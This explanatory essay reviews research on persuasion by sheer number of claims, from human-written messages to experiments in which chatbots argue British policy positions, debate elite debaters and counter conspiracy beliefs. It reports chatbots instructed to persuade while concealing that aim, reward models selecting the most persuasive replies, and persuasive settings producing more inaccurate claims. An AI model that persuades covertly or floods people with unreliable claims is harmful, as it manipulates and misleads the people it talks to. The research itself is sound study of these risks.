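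Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson report that adding claims improves people's impression of a product up to the third claim, but that a fourth makes people sceptical of them all, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014). *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, an article from the business association CBIA, adds that this limit applies only if people believe the source wants to persuade them and have enough attention to spare to draw that conclusion. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reports that the effect replicated only among people who were not forming mental images as they read. The iced coffee did slightly better with nine reasons than with three, which does not fit a peak at three, though people may not have seen someone they follow online as a salesperson.

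### How firm this evidence is

According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, many studies have found that people who care about an issue respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. This is partly because researchers often call an argument strong if it gave readers in a pretest mostly favourable thoughts, so it would be surprising if it failed to persuade other readers who thought about it.

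The evidence on the number of arguments is thinner. Researchers have rarely replicated the classic experiment on both the number and quality of arguments. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments* describes a Dutch project to do so. Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken started work in June 2026 and plan two exact and two approximate replications, followed by a meta-analysis of all the replications. The project runs until June 2029, and its page gives no results yet.

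Several of the later studies also have weaknesses. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, and they always put the weaker arguments before the strong one. They also deliberately chose topics that people had little stake in. Weaver and colleagues recruited students for two of their studies by email, and only 5 to 7% responded. Bergman and colleagues ran much larger experiments, which suggest that the number of arguments alone has little overall effect.

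### What to expect from a gallop

If these findings hold up, a gallop should work best on listeners who do not weigh each claim or cannot tell a weak claim from a strong one. Most people in Eugenie Scott's audiences did not know enough biology to judge Duane Gish's arguments carefully, even though they cared a great deal about evolution and the 1984 experiment suggests that listeners who care about an issue will do so. The uninformed students in the study by Wood and colleagues are probably a better comparison, although Scott's churchgoers had also come wanting Gish to win.

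For the same reason, a false claim can be a strong argument in the sense these experiments use. Anyone can see that a free video is a poor reason to have a health check. Gish's argument from the second law of thermodynamics was wrong, but it would have sounded like a serious scientific objection to someone who had never studied physics. A list of claims like that should work like a list of strong arguments. The speaker takes a risk by adding a claim that sounds silly even to a layperson, which may be one reason Gish told debaters to stick to a few powerful examples.

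People who enjoy thinking things through should be harder to persuade with a long list of arguments. Weaver and colleagues gave 54 students either three or ten reasons to exercise. Among students who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they like to think, intention to exercise averaged 3.66 out of 7 after ten reasons and 4.99 after three. Among low scorers, it was slightly higher after ten reasons than after three (4.62 against 4.21), but that difference could easily be chance.

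Talking fast may also help a galloper. Chaiken cites a 1976 study by Miller and colleagues in which faster speakers seemed more credible and persuaded more. Miller and colleagues found no evidence that speed worked by leaving listeners no time to think of objections.

The trade-off between expertise and intent is harder to apply to a debate. The audience knows that both speakers want to persuade them and expects to hear a long case, so a tenth claim may make a speaker look more knowledgeable without making them look more biased. But Shu and Carlson found that people become suspicious of a fourth claim specifically when they know that the source wants to persuade them. Chatbots tend to persuade more when they make more claims, so suspicion does not always outweigh the benefit of adding claims, but none of the experiments with human-written messages tested a list as long as Gish's.

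A gallop's effect may also wear off. Chaiken telephoned her students about ten days after they had read the interview and found that opinions based on the arguments had lasted better than opinions based on liking the speaker. People who judge a case by its number of arguments are also using a shortcut, and if it works like likability, many of them would move back towards their old opinion. She did not test this directly, because the students who took shortcuts in her experiment ignored the number of arguments.

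## What happens when a chatbot packs a conversation with claims?

Instructing a chatbot to argue with facts and evidence makes it more persuasive, at least on political issues and when measured right after the conversation. It also makes the chatbot produce far more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025.

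The chatbot studies counted claims, whereas the earlier experiments with human-written messages counted arguments. A chatbot that makes 20 claims may be giving only four or five arguments. It can also respond to what the other person writes, unlike an editorial with nine arguments.

### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran three online studies with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but many people joined more than one study, so there were 42,357 different individuals.

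Each participant received one of 707 policy positions at random. One was that the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Another was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the three. Participants also wrote down the reasons for their opinion.

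Participants then had a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The smallest had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most advanced models in May 2025. The model's instructions were to persuade the participant to support the policy, or support it more if they already did, without revealing this goal. The consent form said only that the study might involve talking to an AI.

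A conversation could last up to ten turns. Participants could leave after two and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again.

Most people in the control group also chatted with an AI, but about something harmless such as dogs or digital books. Persuasive impact is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, adjusted for what each person thought at the start. An impact of 10 points means people who discussed the policy ended up 10 points more favourable to it than similar people who discussed something else.

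### Eight ways to persuade

The researchers also varied how the chatbot tried to persuade by giving it one of eight prompts at random. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to lead with the strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion.

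Five of the other prompts each described a different technique. The storytelling prompt asked for stories about people the chatbot had supposedly spoken to online. The social norms prompt told the chatbot to show that other people, especially people like the participant, supported the policy. The debate prompt asked for the mix of devices politicians use in Parliament, such as appeals to history and comparisons with other countries. Moral reframing meant finding out what the participant valued and presenting the policy as a way to uphold it. In deep canvassing, which campaigners also do on doorsteps, the chatbot had to draw out the participant's views and argue only once it understood them. The eighth prompt described all six techniques and let the chatbot mix them.

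The information prompt was the most persuasive. Its effect averaged 10.60 points across the studies, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which only told the chatbot to be persuasive. The mixed prompt came second. Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did worse than the basic prompt.

This result was unexpected under theories that people resist facts that conflict with their political identity, and that persuaders should appeal to identity and values instead. But it doesn't show that deep canvassing fails when people do it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a chatbot may be bad at techniques that depend on empathy. A nine-minute conversation also leaves little time to argue after listening at length.

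### How to count claims

To measure information density, the researchers had GPT-4o list every fact-checkable claim in the chatbots' messages. They told it to leave out anything obvious or very widely known, and to include enough context for someone to check each claim on its own. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, so many messages must have contained none. Each claim counts equally, whether it is true or false, striking or dull. Because GPT-4o read each message separately, a claim repeated in a later message would presumably count twice.

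Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages. The average of their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-4o could therefore tell messages with many claims from those with few, but its totals could still be wrong, since a counter that always found half the claims would correlate perfectly with the true counts. The sampled messages all came from one model and had at most ten claims, so they are a weaker check on the counts for other models.

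The researchers also used a measure that didn't depend on counting claims: they asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Across the eight prompts, the average answer correlated with persuasion more strongly than the claim count did (0.90 against 0.77). That makes it less likely that the main result comes from a quirk in how GPT-4o recognised claims. But people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

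### Claims and persuasion

The third study used only the most advanced models and produced the highest counts. The table shows the average number of claims for each prompt in that study, and how many points more or less persuasive it was than the basic prompt:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation, third study | Difference from basic prompt, third study | Difference from basic prompt, all studies |
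|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.81 | +2.29 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.16 | +1.26 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | +1.87 | +1.37 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 | −1.53 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 | −0.78 |

The chatbots reached 21.8 claims by putting more claims in each message. Messages under the information prompt contained more than three claims on average, compared with fewer than one under the basic prompt, and the conversations were slightly shorter.

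The prompt that led to the most claims was the most persuasive, and the two that led to the fewest were the least persuasive. The social norms prompt is the clearest exception. It produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Many of its claims were presumably about how many people supported the policy, which may be a weaker reason to support it than evidence that the policy works.

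The researchers averaged the claim count and opinion for each prompt in each of four rounds of conversation (the first study had two), which gave 32 pairs of averages. Within a round, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation of 0.77 is much less certain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, so the 0.30 may partly reflect other effects of the prompts.

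The researchers also used all the settings in the experiments, including the model, its training and whether it had personal information about the participant, to predict how many claims a chatbot would make. They then predicted people's opinions from those numbers, and compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the settings directly. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between settings. Among models developers had trained for conversation, such as GPT-4o, it accounted for 75%. The overall figure may be lower because of the small open models, which could be unpersuasive for reasons unrelated to their number of claims. The smallest had an impact of only 1.2 points.

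Both percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, so they do not mean that the number of claims explains 44% of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

### Training a chatbot to pick the most persuasive reply

A chatbot can also become more persuasive without being told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with reward modelling, in which a second model predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be.

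They built the second model from 56,283 conversations in the first study, for which they already knew how much each participant's opinion had changed. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. As additional training, it also predicted the participant's next message and rating of the conversation.

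In the later studies, the reward model chose among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. After each message from the participant, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third study. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This raised the persuasive impact of two open models from Meta's Llama family by 2.32 points and the number of claims they made by 1.15 per conversation. The smaller model, with eight billion parameters, went from 5.9 points to 9.0, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Someone with little computing power could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might restrict it.

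Reward modelling had less effect on the models that companies had already trained. In the third study it added 0.80 points and about 0.3 claims, though the increase in claims was borderline and could be due to chance. In the second study it made no clear difference to either. Each of these models may write such similar replies that the reward model's choice among them makes little difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues stress that claims and persuasion rose together here, but the increase in claims looks too small to be the main reason for the gain in persuasion. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the gain for the Llama models. The reward model must also have favoured replies that were better in other ways, unless the claims it selected were much more persuasive than average.

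The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This added 0.4 claims per conversation but had no clear effect on persuasion.

### How this compares with personalisation and model size

Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added an average of 0.43 points across the methods tested. The researchers gave some of the chatbots the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In the later studies they added details such as age, education and party, and trained some models to use them. The information prompt added about five times as much as personalisation and required no data about the participant.

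Model size mattered more than personalisation. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasive impact. How a company trained its model after this initial training could matter even more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about three points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The newer version also made about three times as many claims, regardless of the prompt.

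To see what these methods could do together, the researchers selected the 500 conversations whose settings a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these 500 conversations, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and a larger share of the claims were inaccurate.

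### What an extra claim is worth

In the third study, chatbots made 21.8 claims per conversation with the information prompt and 4.3 with the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, the 17.5 additional claims should have made the information prompt about 5.2 points more persuasive, but the actual difference was 2.8 points.

The same calculation for all four rounds gives:

| Round | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, information prompt | Predicted difference in points | Actual difference in points |
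|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, first conversation | 2.4 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| First study, second conversation | 1.6 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Second study | 3.4 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Third study | 4.3 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The prediction is roughly right in the first three rounds, where the information prompt added about six claims. In the third study, it is nearly twice the actual difference. Even the low end of the interval, 0.23 points per claim, would predict a difference of 4.0 points there.

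One likely reason is that each extra claim persuades less than the one before. The difference between the mixed prompt and the information prompt in the third study fits this, since 9.4 more claims came with only about one more point of persuasion. Another is that the figure of 0.30 comes from all eight prompts, including deep canvassing, which made only two fewer claims than the basic prompt in the third study but was 3.5 points less persuasive. If deep canvassing did badly for some other reason, such as a lack of time to argue, 0.30 would overstate the effect of each claim.

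Results for individual models also suggest a limit. These are the averages for the information prompt in the third study:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive impact | "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 72 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 80 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 75 |

Grok-3 made 13 more claims than GPT-4.5 but was nearly four points less persuasive, and people felt they had learned less from it. It made about six claims per message, perhaps more than people could take in. But the models differ in many other ways, so Grok-3's claims may just have been worse or less well explained. Grok-3 was still more persuasive with the information prompt than with the other prompts, by 2.8 points for 22 extra claims. That is about 0.13 points per claim, less than half the average.

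The rate of 0.30 points per claim gives impossible results if extended much further. In the third study, people's agreement averaged 74.5 out of 100 after they talked to a chatbot with the information prompt. At that rate, 85 more claims would bring everyone to complete agreement, and any more would push the average above 100.

People would also have to read all those claims. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on persuasion outside an experiment, where nobody pays people to discuss policy with a chatbot for nine minutes. Someone with little interest in politics might stop reading after a couple of statistics.

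### A month later

The researchers asked people from the first study for their opinions again after a month. Conversations with GPT-4o had moved opinions by 8.8 points in the first round and 9.0 in the second. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.8 points, or 36% and 42% of the original.

In the first round, some participants read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved their opinions by 6.1 points at first, and the effect was still 3.0 points a month later. Talking to GPT-4o initially had a much larger effect than the message, but after a month the difference was almost gone.

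These figures combine all eight prompts, so they can't show whether opinions formed in a conversation full of claims last longer than others. People may forget most of the 20 claims and keep the opinion, or the opinion may fade as they forget the claims.

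## Is it the number of claims that persuades, or something that comes with it?

Chatbots change political opinions less when they offer no facts, so claims of some kind clearly matter. It is less certain that the number of claims itself persuades people, because messages with more claims also tend to be longer and sound better informed.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) assigned the prompts at random but not the number of claims, so their study can't show whether the number of claims itself persuades people. Messages written under the information prompt may also have been more fluent, or looked as if more effort had gone into them. Either difference could have changed people's minds, even if the extra claims had no effect. Similarly, longer exam essays tend to get better marks, but few students could raise their marks just by writing more.

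### People against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 study that compared debaters' typing speed with AI's, gives more evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, without telling participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions. The AI persuaders were advanced models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all given the information prompt. As in the 2025 study, a control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

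The researchers first recruited 132 ordinary people from Prolific and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants as human persuaders. They then added 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

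Forty-three debaters came back for a second round after two four-hour coaching sessions. In the sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

| Persuaders | Persuasive impact (points) | AI's lead (points) |
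|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while its other leads come from three experiments combined. Within the same experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached and 4.1 after. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, which was 4.0 below the AI's average.

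### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers also held some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace. They told these models to write short messages and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target length every day to bring the average message length close to the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Claims per conversation | Impact compared with unrestricted AI |
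|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | 0 |

The debaters' claim counts are estimates, based on the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%.

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Shorter conversations can't explain this, since the restricted AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the unrestricted AI's averaged 6.5.

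Participants' ratings suggest that the restriction mainly made the AI less informative. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points, and the AI seemed more human to them with the restriction than without it. These ratings have the same weakness as the learning question in the 2025 study.

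The restriction also changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The AI made about two-thirds fewer claims and used about four-fifths fewer words, and participants had to wait a minute and a half for each reply. Some may have lost interest while waiting. The AI also had less room to explain each claim, about 29 words, down from about 52. The experiment didn't test long messages that arrived slowly or short ones that arrived at once, so it couldn't separate the effect of speed from that of length.

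The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters on persuasiveness, though it made more than twice as many claims. This counts somewhat against the idea that the number of claims is what persuades. Perhaps each of the debaters' claims persuaded more because they chose it better or explained it more fully. Or the restriction may have made the AI less persuasive for reasons unrelated to claims.

### How well claims predict persuasion

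Across 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive impact. The analysis used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups and among the AI versions.

The number of claims could also account for most of AI's lead over people. After the researchers adjusted for this, humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than AI when the restricted AI was left out, and that difference could easily be due to chance. When the restricted AI was included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval −0.1 to 3.0), which is another form of the same awkward result.

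When the researchers put the numbers of claims and words into the same statistical model, the claim count was more strongly associated with persuasion. This is some of the best evidence that claims matter apart from length, but the researchers didn't assign either at random. A persuader who knows a subject well will make more claims about it and will probably also choose better ones.

The relationship rests on only thirteen averages, and just four of them come from humans: ordinary people, tournament performers, and the debaters before and after coaching. These four groups differed in skill, preparation and pay as well as in the number of claims. If better persuaders tend to use more facts, the averages would show the same relationship even if the facts added nothing.

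Coaching tested this more directly because it made the same people use more claims. The debaters made 54% more claims, and their persuasive impact rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. A gain this small is what one should expect even if the number of claims matters. The unrestricted AI made about 12 times as many claims as the uncoached debaters and was 6.0 points more persuasive, or roughly 1.6 points for each doubling of claims. At that rate, 54% more claims would add about one point. The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain.

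At the same rate, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2.3 points, but the two tied, and 2.3 lies outside the interval around that result. The number of claims is therefore a good predictor of the effect of coaching but a poor one of the effect of the restriction.

### Taking the facts away

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether facts matter by preventing a chatbot from using them. Before Canada's federal election that April, more than 1,500 voters talked to a chatbot that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. The chatbot's persuasive effect fell by more than half when it could not refer to facts and data, according to Science in Poland.

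Lin's study compared a chatbot with facts to one without them, so it doesn't show that 30 facts persuade better than 10. People might have responded just as well to a handful of good facts. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, describes this study and the one in *Science* as showing that chatbots work by overwhelming people with information, but Lin's comparison can't support that claim.

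An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to varying the amount. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked. Each participant described the theory and rated how confident they were that it was true, and GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it. Here are three of the versions they tested:

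| Instructions to the chatbot | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |
| Use no evidence or reasoning | not given | under 1 specific factual claim | 3.8 |

Without facts, the chatbot lost about two-thirds of its effect. But the instructions ruled out reasoning as well as evidence. The chatbot instead told stories, drew analogies, and in 91% of its opening messages asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Some participants may have found this irrelevant or irritating. The result therefore shows that rational argument matters, but it can't isolate the effect of facts.

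The short version made about a third fewer claims than the standard one and did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. If each claim added 0.30 points, the average in the 2025 study, the short version would have done about 2.6 points worse. The interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better, so a loss that large is unlikely. A smaller loss is still possible, and would make sense if the 20th claim adds much less than the fifth.

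The chatbot shortened its messages mainly by dropping friendly remarks, and kept most of its evidence. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right evidence may matter more than the amount. That seems especially plausible for conspiracy theories, because people had told the chatbot exactly why they believed, and a single good answer to that reason could produce most of the effect. In a second experiment, using GPT-5.2, one tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

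Persuading someone that a belief is false may also differ from persuading them to support a policy. No single fact can settle whether a tax is worth having, so a longer list of claims might help more for a policy. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points between versions. Their short version also cut both words and claims, as the restriction on AI did.

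### Confident words and apparent expertise

AI might also persuade by sounding certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time.

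Claude used more "maximizers", words of extreme degree such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues tested maximizers and four other features of the text, including its length and positivity, in one statistical model. Only maximizers explained a statistically significant part of Claude's advantage.

Maximizers explained only about 1.4 of its nearly eight points, however. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, so the study gives little reason to dismiss length. Liu and colleagues did not include the number of claims in the model, so some of the apparent effect of length could be due to the number of claims. DeepSeek v3, tested in a second study, used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

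In the contest over British policies, AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders and still won. Its lead did not shrink after adjusting for maximizers and other words that show how sure a writer is. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different. Someone stuck on a trivia question mainly wants to know whether their partner knows the answer, and confidence is a useful clue to that. It is much less useful for deciding whether a policy is a good idea.

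Another possibility is that people defer to AI because they think it is an expert. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), tested this by describing the chatbot as an expert without saying it was an AI, so that people would assume it was human. It found no evidence that this made the chatbot less persuasive, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special respect for machines, though it could still depend on respect for experts. A list of facts makes almost anyone look knowledgeable, as the email with nine arguments did, and a label can't remove that impression.

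People also respond to what they believe about the persuader's motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The chatbot in that study averaged 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the average in the 2025 study, probably because it was a newer model. Costello and colleagues also told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The AI's effect on those participants was an estimated 1.8 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

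### Three ways more claims could persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims would persuade better, assuming that claims do persuade and that length, speed and style don't explain the whole effect. Their data aren't enough to distinguish between the three.

The simplest explanation of persuasion by volume is that each claim adds a little. A person who hears that a policy would save money, and then that it worked in Denmark, has two reasons to support it, and each moves them a bit further towards doing so. This resembles the adding and averaging models from the research on human-written messages.

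A second possibility is that most claims don't persuade a given person, but a longer list is more likely to include one that does. If each claim had a 10% chance of persuading a particular listener, independently of the others, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five claims worked. Twelve claims would raise that to 72% and 37 claims to 98%. The later claims would add little because most listeners would already have heard one that persuaded them.

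Or people may treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them much. The students who would have left university before the comprehensive exams began seem to have done this when given nine arguments.

Personalisation added less than half a point in the 2025 study, which is slight evidence against the idea that people mostly need one claim that suits them. If they did, a chatbot given their opinions and background should find that claim sooner. But age, party and a few sentences of explanation may not be enough to guess which fact will change someone's mind.

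A better experiment would first separate the number of claims from everything else. The same chatbot could make 5, 15 or 30 claims in conversations of equal length and speed, drawing them at random from a list that people had already rated for strength. When it made fewer claims, it would use the spare words to explain them. If 30 claims still persuaded people most, neither length nor delay could be the reason. But the chatbot would have less room to explain each claim, so if the number of claims made no difference, it could be because extra claims persuaded people no more than better explanations did.

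Two more groups could help to explain why the number of claims matters. People in the first would see only the three claims they had picked as most relevant to them in a survey some weeks earlier. If a long list works because it includes a claim that matters to the reader, these three should do nearly as well as 30. The second group would see a few strong claims padded with weak ones. If people take the number of claims as a sign of strength, the padding should help, especially among those who care little about the issue. If they weigh each claim, the padding should add little or even hurt, as it did in the health check experiment.

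### Opinions and actions

Facts seem to have much less of an advantage when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

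In the first experiment, the information prompt increased support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for one chosen at random from 200 other persuasive prompts. But it did no better at getting signatures, which rose by about 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the others.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. The information prompt was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Prompts that asked people to plan how they would act, or to build up from smaller commitments, raised signatures by about 21 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised them most, by 23.7 points.

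Participants' sense of having learned something was also strongly correlated with changes in opinion across the versions of the chatbot (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). A correlation with signing would have been hard to detect, since the second experiment had only eight strategies, all of which worked fairly well. Even so, the information prompt came last, which is hard to explain if more facts are always better.

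One reason may be that opinions and signing changed in different people. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signing rose mostly among those who already did. Supporters don't need more reasons to agree, but they may need someone to ask them to sign or to help them get round to it.

The right kind of information might still help. In the last of the four contest experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The experiment didn't test Claude with a different prompt, so the facts may not be why it did better. Participants also rated Claude higher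 on every other technique the researchers asked about, and the biggest gap was in helping them plan to give.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers asked the contest's participants to rate the same policies again. The 2,782 people who answered had talked to their persuader five to ten months earlier. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect could be zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

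How long the effects lasted gives a hint about whether people were just counting claims. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's long, instant messages may have left participants less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. It kept about 14% of its original size, compared with 5% for theirs. The remaining effects are too small and uncertain to show that the AI's lasted better, but they give no sign that it persuaded people in a shallower way.

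The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and it covered people who had volunteered for paid studies. For a political campaign, losing most of the effect would matter more than the remaining lead over human persuaders. The campaign would need to reach voters close to an election or talk to them more than once, and the researchers say the effect of repeated conversations still has to be tested.

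## Why does accuracy fall as claims multiply, and do listeners notice?

Most of the chatbots' claims in the 2025 study were accurate, but the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive usually made it less accurate too. Nobody has established why. The little evidence on listeners suggests they don't notice.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim accuracy, the share of fact-checkable claims that a checker rates as more accurate than inaccurate. It was 81% overall, but much lower when they gave the two most persuasive models the information prompt:

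| Model | Claim accuracy, other prompts | Claim accuracy, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), third study | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

The information prompt reduced accuracy less in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o than in the March 2025 version. The older version also made fewer claims and was less persuasive. Overall, its claims were 12.5 percentage points more accurate.

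More capable models were not always more accurate. Among the open models the researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones made fewer errors. But in the second study, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about the same share as a Llama model with eight billion parameters. GPT-3.5, more than two years older, was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

### How far to trust the ratings

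Checking all 466,769 claims at three minutes each would take one person more than ten years of full-time work. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and gave a short justification with links. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Using average scores instead gave essentially the same results.

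The two professional fact-checkers who had counted claims in 198 messages also rated their accuracy, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's. That is high, but Hackenburg and colleagues had picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and raters agree more easily on such a sample than on ordinary messages, most of which are fairly accurate. As with the claim counts, the sample covered only one model, and the correlation could be high even if the checking model were always too harsh.

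Professional fact-checkers don't always agree with each other either. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the study that barred a chatbot from using facts before the Canadian election, tested a different AI checker on 207 web articles. The checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the average rating of three professionals, whose own ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with one another. All three professionals gave the same verdict on 114 of the articles.

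The information prompt may also make claims look less accurate than they are, because the little-known facts it calls for are probably harder to find online. A checker that finds no evidence for or against a claim might score it 50, which counts as inaccurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the same checking method in 2026, and 284 of the 545 claims it counted as inaccurate had scored exactly 50.

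Comparisons within a study are more reliable than the percentages themselves. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 16 points higher in the third study than in the second, a difference as large as any between prompts in the table.

### More false claims, but also more true ones

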